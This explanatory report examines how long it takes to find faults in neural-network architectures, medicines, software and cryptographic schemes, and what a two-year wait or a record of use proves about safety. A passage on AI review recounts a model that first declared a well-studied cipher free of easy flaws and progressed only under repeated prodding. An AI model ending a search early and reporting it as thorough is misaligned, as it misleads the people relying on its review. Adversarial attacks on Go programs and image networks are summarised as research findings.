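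In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the convolutional network was responsible by training a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer instead. It lost to the same kind of attack. They suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program practises only against itself and may never meet certain strategies. Training on examples of the attack, which KataGo's developer had been doing since December 2022, did not solve the problem either. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92% of games after some further training against the new program.

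A waiting period for architectures does little about faults in training and even less about faults in the surrounding software. RAND reports that most real-world failures start in the code that connects a model to other tools, for example when that code lets the model chain steps together unsafely.

### Two of the seven within two years

Each lag in the table is measured from the publication of the design in which the fault became known. The first five faults come from the architecture.

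| Fault | Design and date | First report | Lag | Measured effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to small shifts | Modern convolutional networks, 2012 | 2017, a year before Azulay and Weiss | About 5 years | Up to about 30% of answers changed | Partial: blurring, more varied training |
| Attention sinks | Transformer, June 2017 | Xiao and colleagues, September 2023 | 6 years 3 months | Perplexity of 5,158 instead of 5.40 | Keep the first four tokens |
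| Artefact tokens | Vision transformer, October 2020 | Darcet and colleagues, September 2023 | 2 years 11 months | Local detail lost in about 2% of tokens | Registers |
| Dependence on other users' inputs | Sparse mixture of experts, January 2017 | Hayes and colleagues, February 2024 | 7 years | One wrong sum in a toy experiment | Remove the limit on each expert |
| Weak copying | Mamba, December 2023 | Jelassi and colleagues, February 2024 | 2 months | Worse than a transformer one-seventh the size | Add attention layers |
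| Adversarial examples | AlexNet, late 2012 | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 | 1 year | Wrong answers for every image tried | Partial: special training |
| Losing strategies in Go | KataGo, February 2019 | Wang and colleagues, November 2022 | 3 years 8 months | Over 97% of games lost | None complete by mid-2024 |

Only two of the seven failures, weak copying and adversarial examples, were found within two years. The median lag was 3 years 8 months. Of the five faults that come from the architecture, only weak copying was found within two years.

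These results depend heavily on the starting dates. Convolutional networks go back to at least 1989, and S4, an earlier state-space model, appeared in late 2021. With those starting dates, none of the seven faults was found within two years. But counting the artefact tokens from the release of DINOv2 in 2023 shortens their lag to a few months and raises the number of faults found within two years to three.

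The count of two in seven also cannot be used to predict how many of a new design's faults will appear within two years. All seven faults are famous, partly because they surprised people who thought they knew the design. Developers find many other faults in the first weeks and fix them before publishing anything, so the typical lag looks longer than it is. Leaving out faults that nobody has found yet makes it look shorter, because their lags will be longer still. A recorded lag also cannot be longer than the design's age. Mamba is only three years old, so its record cannot yet include a fault that takes six years to find.

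Some lags mostly reflect when people began to use a design in a certain way. Attention sinks became a practical problem when developers wanted chatbots to hold long conversations, and Xiao and colleagues published their paper on them less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Mixtral had been available for only about two months when Hayes and colleagues tested it. The limit on tokens per expert was also newer than the first sparse mixture of experts, though it was in use by 2021.

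Even the date of a first report can be uncertain. Xiao and colleagues mention that researchers working on model compression had already noticed something similar to attention sinks. A company may also know about a fault long before it tells anyone.

The table can still show that a two-year wait sometimes fails. A company that adopted vision transformers in October 2022 would have followed the rule but learned about artefact tokens eleven months later. Aviation sets a stricter standard. *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén) interprets US and European rules as requiring engineers to know all the limitations of any new technology installed on an aircraft. Five of the seven designs would not have met that standard after two years of publication.

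### Older faults in newer designs

Once someone has described a fault, testing a new design for it is usually quick. The faults to test for depend on which parts the new design shares with older ones.

The memory limit that Jelassi and colleagues proved applies to any model that relies only on a fixed-size memory, including models with only linear attention. It does not apply to hybrids that also have ordinary attention layers, which Jelassi and colleagues recommended as a remedy. Whether it applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro is less clear, because that model's attention layers attend only to selected tokens. The model can find one phone number among a million tokens only if its indexer selects the right line or a summary happens to include the number. Results from small Mamba models cannot show how well this works. A hospital could test it by inserting a known fact at different places in notes of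 the usual length and asking the model for that fact.

Attention sinks can occur wherever softmax makes the attention weights add up to one, including in the attention layers of many hybrid models. The gates that Qiu and colleagues added to attention in 2025 should reduce the need for sinks, because a gate value near zero suppresses a layer's attention output.

Keeping the first four tokens might not help diffusion language models, which refine many words of a passage at once instead of writing them in order. Xiao and colleagues think the first tokens become attention sinks because every later token can attend to them. In a diffusion model that lets all tokens attend to one another, the first few don't have this advantage, so sinks could form elsewhere, as they do in vision transformers.

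### New views of individual neurons

Researchers can also be wrong for years about how an established design works. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues argued that a single neuron was no more meaningful than a random combination of neurons. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts when it has more concepts to represent than neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

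Several papers challenged this view in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) showed that neurons describe a language model's calculations as compactly as the features from sparse autoencoders. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) estimated that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Between 2% and 4% remained unexplained.

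Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the best-known early evidence for superposition and now considers it a misreading. A neuron that seems to mix unrelated things has often developed from a single idea. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself". Changing the architecture can also make neurons easier to interpret. In InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, Cammarata and colleagues could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of them became easy to interpret.

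Two more papers followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, argued on technical grounds that people can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will activate. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A neuron can still add the same thing for unrelated reasons. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John of the Gospels.

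The new view has critics. Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, rising from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. That is a lot of neurons to check, even if each one is easy to understand. The 90% figure still needs an independent test, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

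Another common assumption is that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in a model's internal values. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Hewitt advises people who work on safety not to rely on this assumption.

The transformer was nine years old when these results appeared. A hospital supplier that saw no point in inspecting its model's neurons in 2024 would now have reason to reconsider, even if the model had not changed.

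## How much assurance two years of publication gives

Seven famous faults are too few to show how much protection a two-year wait gives. Much larger samples exist for medicines and software, because approval dates and code histories record when each drug or line of code appeared. Cryptography offers fewer cases, but its designers publish schemes years before use so that others can attack them, and the two-year rule is meant to give neural networks roughly the same scrutiny.

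### Waiting seven years for a new medicine

In medicine, the US advocacy organisation Public Citizen advises patients to wait at least seven years before taking a new drug, unless it is a rare "breakthrough" with a documented advantage over older drugs. *The seven year rule for safer prescribing*, the organisation's own account of the rule, explains that trials before approval can show whether a drug works but are too small to reveal any but the most common harms. Rarer harms emerge once hundreds of thousands of people have taken the drug.

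Public Citizen's rule for new drugs began in 1999 as a five-year wait, based on an impression of when problems usually appeared. In 2002, Lasser and colleagues checked that impression against 548 drugs approved in the US between 1975 and 1999. They estimated that over 25 years, 20% of new drugs would either leave the market for safety reasons or gain a new black box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Half of these changes and 15 of the 16 withdrawals came within seven years. A month later, Public Citizen announced the longer wait in *New Research Results on Safety of Newly Approved Drugs* (2002).

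By these figures, about 20 of every 100 new drugs will eventually have a serious safety change, 10 of them in the first seven years. Of the 90 drugs with a clean record after seven years, 10 will have a change later, or 11%. Waiting seven years therefore cuts the risk of a serious safety change from about 20% to 11%, although it does remove nearly all the drugs that were dangerous enough to withdraw.

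Other studies give very different medians, depending on what they count as a problem and how long they follow each drug. Downing and colleagues (2017) found a median of 4.2 years to the first safety problem among 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, counting official safety announcements as well as withdrawals and black box warnings. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a median of 2.2 years for 52 cancer drugs, 36 of which had some safety action. Most of those actions were new entries under "warnings and precautions", which are less serious. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) extends the 2002 sample to drugs approved up to 2009. According to The Hospitalist, the sample contained 748 drugs, and half of the black box warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years.

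Official action also comes well after the first evidence of harm. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that, for drugs launched after 1960, the median time from launch was 4 years to the first reported adverse reaction and 10 years to the first withdrawal. Public Citizen gives the example of the diet drug sibutramine, which was approved in 1997 despite clear evidence of cardiovascular risk and stayed on the US market until 2010. The review of 462 products also found shorter delays for newer drugs, but part of that trend may be an illusion, because a recently launched drug can only appear on a list of withdrawn drugs if it was withdrawn quickly.

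### Security holes in old software

In software, the closest equivalent is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter tracked the vulnerabilities reported in the operating system OpenBSD from 1998 to 2005. They chose OpenBSD because its developers were unusually careful about security and recorded every change to the code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the study's starting version, and half of those took at least 2.6 years to be reported. The true median must be longer, because some vulnerabilities had not been found by the end of the study and some of the code was older than the starting version.

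The study found 87 of the original vulnerabilities, but only 27 of them surfaced in the first two years. One of Ozment and Schechter's statistical models implies that the 87 were 67.6% of the total, which would be about 129. On that estimate, about one in five surfaced in the first two years.

Age did eventually help OpenBSD. People reported 58 of its original vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Rescorla's earlier analysis, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at the same rate for years. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

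*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger sample, 5,436 vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects. It measured the time from the change that introduced each vulnerability to the change that fixed it. The table shows five of the projects and the overall result.

| Project | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium (browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
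| Firefox (browser) | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network analysis) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All eleven projects | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

Chromium is the only one of the eleven with a median lifetime below two years. The individual lifetimes are unreliable because Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated most of the vulnerabilities' starting dates, typically with errors of two or three years. These errors roughly cancel out over a large sample. A bigger problem is that the sample contains only vulnerabilities that somebody has found and fixed, so it provides no information about those that remain.

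### Eleven quiet years for SIKE

SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It was based on SIDH, a scheme published in 2011, and was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. In 2021, *The Case for SIKE*, by Costello, a member of the SIKE team, defended it against the criticism that it was too new. The first argument, under the heading "A decade unscathed", was that other famous schemes had fared worse in their first ten years. One of the oldest lost much of its expected security after three years, and a scheme called NTRU needed larger keys after about one. Costello argued that a scheme should be judged more by how long attackers had gone without making progress than by its age alone.

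SIKE did well on both measures, but both were misleading. Castryck and Decru note that it advanced to the fourth round of the competition on 5 July 2022. By 30 July, news that they had broken it had reached NIST's public forum, where Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, quoted a running time of about an hour on a single processor core for the smallest version. Castryck and Decru, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, later reduced this to about ten minutes. The SIKE team now tells people on its website not to use it.

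The attack relies on a theorem from 1997, fourteen years before SIDH, but nobody had publicly connected the theorem to the scheme during the quiet period. Costello had acknowledged that far fewer people understood SIKE's mathematics than that of its main rivals, and treated this mostly as an obstacle to adoption. In hindsight, it was also a reason to give the eleven quiet years less weight. NIST cryptographer Lily Chen told FedScoop that SIKE had needed further study before NIST could be confident enough to make it a standard.

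### A formula for quiet years

We can extend the calculation for the seven-year rule to any waiting period by making an assumption about how quickly flaws are found. Let p be the probability, before any waiting, that a design has a serious flaw, and let m be the median discovery time, the number of years within which half of all such flaws are found. The simplest assumption is that a hidden flaw has the same chance of being found each year. Half of the flaws are then still hidden after m years, a quarter after 2m years, and a fraction 2^(−T/m) after T years.

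A design may have gone T years without a reported flaw because it has none, which has probability 1 − p. Or it may have a flaw that is still hidden, which has probability p·2^(−T/m). The chance that a quiet design is flawed is the second probability divided by the sum of the two:

probability of a flaw after T quiet years = p·2^(−T/m) / (1 − p + p·2^(−T/m))

Suppose that 50 of 100 designs have a serious flaw (p = 0.5) and that the median discovery time is one year. After two years, 12.5 of the 50 flaws are still hidden on average. The designs with no known serious flaw are those 12.5 and the 50 sound ones, so 12.5 / 62.5 = 20% of them are flawed. The table gives the results for slower discovery and longer waits.

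| Median discovery time (m) | After 2 quiet years | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 years (software vulnerabilities) | 39% | 24% | 9% |
| 4.2 years (medicines approved 2001–2010) | 42% | 30% | 16% |
| 7 years (serious changes to medicines, 1975–1999) | 45% | 38% | 27% |
| 42 years | 49% | 48% | 46% |

Two years without a reported flaw are good evidence only if serious flaws are usually found quickly. If the median time to discovery is 4.2 years, they reduce the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 42%, and if it is 42 years, they make almost no difference. The seven neural-network faults had a median lag of 3 years 8 months, which gives 41%, but the sample is too small for that figure to be reliable. The formula also makes the break of SIKE less surprising. With a median of 4.2 years and the same 50% starting chance, there would still have been a 16%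 chance of a serious flaw when Costello wrote, after ten years in which none had been reported.

The result depends on the starting value of 50%, which is a guess. With m = 4.2, two years without the discovery of a serious fault reduce the chance that a design has one from 10% to 7%, or from 90% to 87%. Every major type of architecture among the seven cases had at least one serious fault, so the higher starting value may be more accurate for neural networks. In that case, a company should assume that its chosen design has an undiscovered fault and plan for it, whether the design is four months or four years old.

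### Scrutiny determines how long discovery takes

The formula uses calendar time only because it is easy to measure. People find flaws by testing a design, attacking it or using it, and m depends on how much of this work they do. Suppose it takes 42 person-years of competent examination to have an even chance of finding a certain flaw. The median discovery time is then one year for a popular design that receives 42 person-years of examination a year, 4.2 years for a design that receives 10, and 42 years for a design that receives only one. Three designs published on the same day could therefore fall in three different rows of the table.

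*Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) provides some direct evidence for this. It examined vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software and two Apache servers. For Mozilla and one of the servers, Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. The causation may partly run the other way, since a burst of vulnerabilities would bring in more people to fix them. In medicine, many of a drug's risks are found through its use in patients. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that these drugs gained new black box warnings at a rate of 3.4% a year, and suggests that one reason is the growing number of patient-years of treatment. But wider use only helps if someone reports what happened, and Public Citizen's account implies that no more than about 10% of adverse drug reactions reach the regulator.

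Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people had searched OpenBSD for vulnerabilities, so some of the decline in reports might mean that people had moved on to other programs. The same uncertainty applies to any design with few or no reported flaws, since fifty teams may have examined it or none.

It would be better to ask how thoroughly people have examined the design. Christey (2006), in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, proposed judging software by how extensively people had audited it, who they were, and how complex the discovered flaws were. Complexity is useful because if the latest faults found in a program are obscure and took ingenuity to find, the easy ones have probably gone. A long list of old bugs can therefore be a good sign. A company could judge an image network the same way. A design whose latest reported fault appears only with an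 unusual scanner setting has probably had more scrutiny than one with no reported faults.

### Why the rate may not be constant

The formula assumes that a hidden flaw is as likely to surface in the first year as in the tenth. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that this assumption fits their combined data from eleven projects well. A constant rate would make the median lifetime 69% of the mean, and in the combined data it is 72%. But for OpenSSL the median is 96% of the mean, and for Tcpdump it is slightly above the mean. Too few vulnerabilities surfaced early in those two projects for a constant rate to describe them well. Ozment and Schechter also found that constant-rate models did not fit OpenBSD.

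Discovery of flaws can start slowly. In OpenBSD, 27 of the original vulnerabilities surfaced in the first two years and 24 in the third year. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) uses the term "honeymoon effect" in its study of the period between a program's release and its fourth reported vulnerability. A slow start is plausible for neural networks too, because researchers have to learn a new architecture and build tools for it before they can find subtle flaws. If so, the first two years are the least informative, and the formula overstates the assurance that a two-year wait gives.

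Discovery can also slow down over time, because people find the easy flaws first. Suppose half of all serious flaws are easy to find, with a median discovery time of one year, and half are hard, with a median of 20 years. If a design starts with a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, two years without a discovery reduce that chance to 37%, and another two reduce it only to 32%. About four-fifths of the flaws that remain after the first two years are hard ones, which further waiting reveals slowly. The best argument for a short waiting period over a long one is that most of the benefit comes early, but this holds only if people examine the design early on.

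A design's chance of being broken sometimes jumps. SIKE's rose abruptly, rather than gradually through the 2010s, when a few people working separately saw that the 1997 theorem might apply. Past records cannot predict such a jump, which may affect every design of the same kind at once.

### The Lindy effect

People who trust old designs sometimes appeal to the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer a technology or a book has lasted, the longer it is likely to go on lasting. Suppose the share of technologies still in use at age t is proportional to 1/t^a, where a is greater than 1. A technology that has reached age t will then last another t/(a − 1) years on average. If a = 2, the expected remaining use is two years for a two-year-old architecture and nine years for the nine-year-old transformer. If technologies instead fell out of use at a constant rate, the expected remaining use would be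 the same for both.

This may be a reasonable way to predict which architectures will still have software support in 2035, but those architectures aren't necessarily safe. Survival is evidence of safety only if users would have noticed the harm, traced it to the design and stopped using it. Sibutramine stayed on the market for 13 years, although the evidence against it existed from the start. Convolutional networks stayed in use after the discovery that a one-pixel shift can change their answers, because they were still more useful than the alternatives. If a hospital's software misses a collapsed lung, the hospital may never learn that the architecture was to blame, because doctors also miss some. It then keeps using the product. Users also abandon safe designs when something cheaper becomes available.

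Costello's measure avoids part of this problem because it counts years in which people tried and failed to break a scheme, which is closer to evidence of safety than years of sales. SIKE's collapse shows that it also matters who was trying and what they knew.

### Review by AI models

HAWK, a digital signature scheme entered in a later NIST competition, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that halves its effective key strength. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with it was not an expert in this type of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor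 of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it and argues that the evaluation process worked, because the flaw was found before anyone relied on the scheme. This is a fair view of NIST's process, which continues until the experts are satisfied. It is less reassuring about a fixed two-year wait, which would have ended before the flaw was found.

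The case could be read to mean that two years is now too long. If AI models made discovery ten times faster, a median discovery time of 4.2 years would fall to about five months, and six months without a discovery would give as much assurance as five years did before. A company that could buy a thorough review in a week would have little reason to wait for volunteers to do one.

But two years can also be too short, particularly for designs that reached that age recently. Anthropic reports that within a single year, language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. An architecture published in mid-2024 therefore spent most of its first two years without being examined by models this capable. If no flaws were reported in that time, that mainly shows that people using older methods hadn't found any. Researchers who apply the newer methods could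 still find a series of flaws, and attackers can use the same models.

Fuzzing, an earlier wave of automation, suggests that such a round could last a long time. It feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, and it became common in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected it to uncover many old vulnerabilities at once, after which the average age of new finds would drop. By 2020, they had seen no such pattern in the Linux kernel. Fuzzers kept finding very old flaws, some of them about 13 years old, as people thought of new ways to apply them. The code for USB devices yielded one batch in 2017 and another in 2019, and researchers with a different tool then found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. When a review finds nothing, a different tool, or the same tool used differently, may still find flaws.

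The same applies to AI models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, so even the best missed some. A design's reputation can also limit the search. When Anthropic asked for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the model first replied that such a well-studied design had no easy flaws left to find. It made progress only after researchers repeatedly told it to look for new ideas. If a company asks a model to review a famous architecture, the model could stop early in the same way, and the company could mistake its answer for the result of a thorough search.

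Checking the results also takes people's time. Mythos Preview found its AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because the researchers could run it from start to finish. Many faults in neural networks can also be tested directly. If a model generates the hypothesis that a one-pixel shift changes a network's answer, an engineer can shift an image and run the network again. A claim that a design will lose small details on some future type of scanner is much harder to confirm.

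AI review is also limited by the material a model can examine. It can read code, analyse the mathematics of a layer and generate millions of test images, but it can't produce ten years of data from real patients or show how radiologists will respond to a wrong answer when they are tired. How quickly faults of that sort surface will still depend on how much the system is used, just as finding a drug's rare side effects depends on how many people take it.

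Whether AI speeds up or slows down discovery, assurance is therefore better measured by the amount and type of examination since publication than by years. That includes which tools people used and when. For the X-ray company, this means giving both candidate networks the same AI-assisted review, with equal budgets and equal freedom to run experiments. If the review finds a serious fault in the established network that years of publication had not revealed, the company will have learned that those years gave little assurance. If it finds nothing in either network, the older design still has an advantage, but only for the kinds of fault that the review could not have found.

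## What other people's use of a design proves about yours

Some faults appear only in use, so a design that many organisations already run may be safer than one that experts have only reviewed. Safety engineers call the formal version of this idea "proven in use". If a component has run for long enough without a dangerous failure, a company may offer that record as evidence that the component is fit for a similar use. The argument suits components that stay the same for years. An architecture alone cannot qualify, because only a trained model can run and build up a record.

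### The conditions for proven in use

Two standards accept the argument: IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, by an engineer at the chip maker, describes it as an alternative route for products whose developers did not follow the standard but which have a long operating history. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, derive the conditions from the statistics behind the argument:

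- The components in the record must be very similar to the one that the company wants to use. If developers fix a bug, the result usually counts as a different component.
- The conditions of use must also be similar, including the normal variation in them.
- Every failure must be observable, and someone must record it.
- The record must show how long each unit was in use and when it was out of service.

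ISO 26262 also requires an analysis of changes. Schlummer's German dissertation on the argument, *Beitrag zur Entwicklung einer alternativen Vorgehensweise* (2012), explains that even new calibration data count as a change to the component if they could affect its safety. The company must also analyse changes around the component, such as a new mounting position or an update to a part that interacts with it.

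A neural network's weights affect its behaviour far more than most calibration settings do. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that the software and the chip must be completely identical, with a history of perhaps a year or longer under IEC 61508, which stops developers from quickly improving a model by retraining it. If the X-ray company retrains its network on new images, it has a new component with no history of use, even though the architecture is unchanged. A competitor's network with the same architecture but different weights is also a different component.

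ETAS (2026), a supplier of automotive software, calls the argument from past use "very questionable" as a way to approve even ordinary open-source programs for safety-critical use. Companies usually get published AI architectures as open-source code, so the same doubt applies to that code.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below λ, a company needs a record so long that a component with rate λ would have had only a 1 − C chance of getting through it. Setting e^(−λt) equal to 1 − C gives the number of failure-free hours:

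t = −ln(1 − C) / λ

The top of the fraction is about 1.2 for 70% confidence, 3.0 for 95% and 4.6 for 99%.

One unit that runs continuously for two years collects 17,520 hours. If it never fails, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3.0 / 17,520, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That upper limit equals an average of one failure every eight months, so a fairly unreliable component could still run for two years without failing.

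Carmakers need much longer records. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. The table gives the limits that Schlummer reports from a text of the standard's first edition. The last column assumes 400 hours of driving a year, a common industry figure.

| Level | Highest permitted incident rate per hour | Hours needed with no incidents | Hours needed with one incident | Cars needed for one year with no incidents |
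|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | 10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 24 million | 30,000 |
| ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁸ | 120 million | 244 million | 300,000 |
| ASIL D | 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 billion | 2.4 billion | 3 million |

These hours give only 70% confidence, so a component exactly at the limit would have a 30% chance of passing by luck. Reaching 95% confidence would take two and a half times as many hours. Analog Devices gets the same 12 million hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷ from the formula in the 2018 edition, which ISO (2018) now lists as due for revision. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same limits for C and D, but limits ten times looser for A and B.

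The railway signalling standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment for its two highest safety levels, along with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard gives no further explanation. This only partly resembles the two-year publication rule, because the standard counts years of recorded operation, whereas an architecture can be public for two years without anyone running it. A million hours without a failure also show only that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, at 95% confidence. That limit is too high even for level 2 of the four safety levels in IEC 61508, which allows at most 10⁻⁶ per hour.

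Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explained why such records cannot establish the very low failure rates expected of critical systems. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. They also noted that if every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance of surviving another s hours after t failure-free hours is t / (t + s). Two years without a failure would therefore give an even chance of two more.

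All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. Schlummer objects that complex electronics often fail more early in their lives, and that the standard gives no detailed method for such cases. A neural network's failure rate can also change because its patients, scanners and users change.

The X-ray network also can't be expected to have a failure-free record, because it misses 7 of every 100 collapsed lungs. The company could still apply the method to one rare failure, such as giving the wrong answer after a one-pixel shift, and count images instead of hours. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one image in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 images in a row without such an error.

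### What evidence from before the record adds

A company usually starts with some idea of how reliable its system is. It may have proved some of the system's properties or built similar systems. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the operating record, but the usual method requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify all of these probabilities in such detail, and the answer depends heavily on them when the record contains few or no failures.

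Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below some ambitious goal ε. Many complete sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that makes the final claim weakest. For a record without failures, the worst case puts all of θ exactly at the goal and the remaining 1 − θ just above the limit p that the company wants to rule out. The number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is then approximately:

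n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set the limit at the US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal at one hundredth of that rate. The standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that the car is within the limit. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs only 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

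The same formula applies to the X-ray company's rare failure mode. Suppose the company's goal is one error in 10,000 images and the limit is one in 1,000. If the company is 90% confident beforehand that the system meets the goal, it needs about 830 images without an error, but about 5,700 if it is only 10% confident. The standard calculation gives 3,000.

An architecture's track record can inform θ. If nine out of ten networks that other teams built with a similar design and recipe had met the goal, the company would have some basis for a high θ. It would still have to test its own network, but with fewer images. If the other networks had a different recipe or did a different job, θ should be lower. Zhao and colleagues look for strong prior confidence mainly in simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and a design's popularity is much weaker support than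 that kind of verification.

The method cannot support a claim better than the goal ε, however long the record. An assumption that is cautious for one question can also be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst case for the average failure rate gives overconfident answers about whether the rate is below a limit.

The record also needs to distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found that logs that show when a classifier failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. If a hospital tells the X-ray company only that its network made four errors in 50,000 images, the company can't know how many of the four were missed collapsed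 lungs.

### Records under new conditions

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed on 4 June 1996 because of software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked. The software was part of the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's motion, and it converted several measurements into a smaller number format. Ariane 4's programmers protected four of these measurements against values too large for that format, but left three unprotected to save computing time. They thought those three were physically limited or had a wide margin. One of the three depended on horizontal motion, and Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. The main and backup computers ran the same software, so the conversion failed on both, and the autopilot processed their diagnostic messages as flight data.

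Schäbe and Braband describe the decision to reuse the system as a proven-in-use argument, which the builders had relied on to reduce their testing. They count 116 Ariane 4 missions from 1988 to 2003 and assume that the component worked in all of them. Even this full record, which includes missions after the accident, shows only that the component fails on fewer than one launch in 39, at 95% confidence. A longer record would not have helped, because the value could never grow large enough to cause the failure as long as Ariane 4 stayed within its usual flight path.

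Conditions can also change without anyone moving the system. The Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. Schäbe and Braband guess that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first incident. If they are right, the record at that point would have supported a claim of fewer than one overdose in about 17,000 treatments, but the next 50,000 or so treatments included six overdoses, or one in about 8,300.

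Safety depends on both a component and its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the US aviation regulator certifies only whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. The National Academies report a similar problem in medical imaging, where performance often drops when a system trained at a university hospital is moved to a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas.

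A safety record from one place may still count as evidence in another. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and is about to move to a second, and calculated how many more miles it would need to support the same claim there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no more miles. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million more, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is larger than the 69 million needed in the first city because the calculation there used the assessor's 90% confidence that the car met its goal. The calculation for the second city instead uses the weaker belief that the city is probably no more dangerous than the first.

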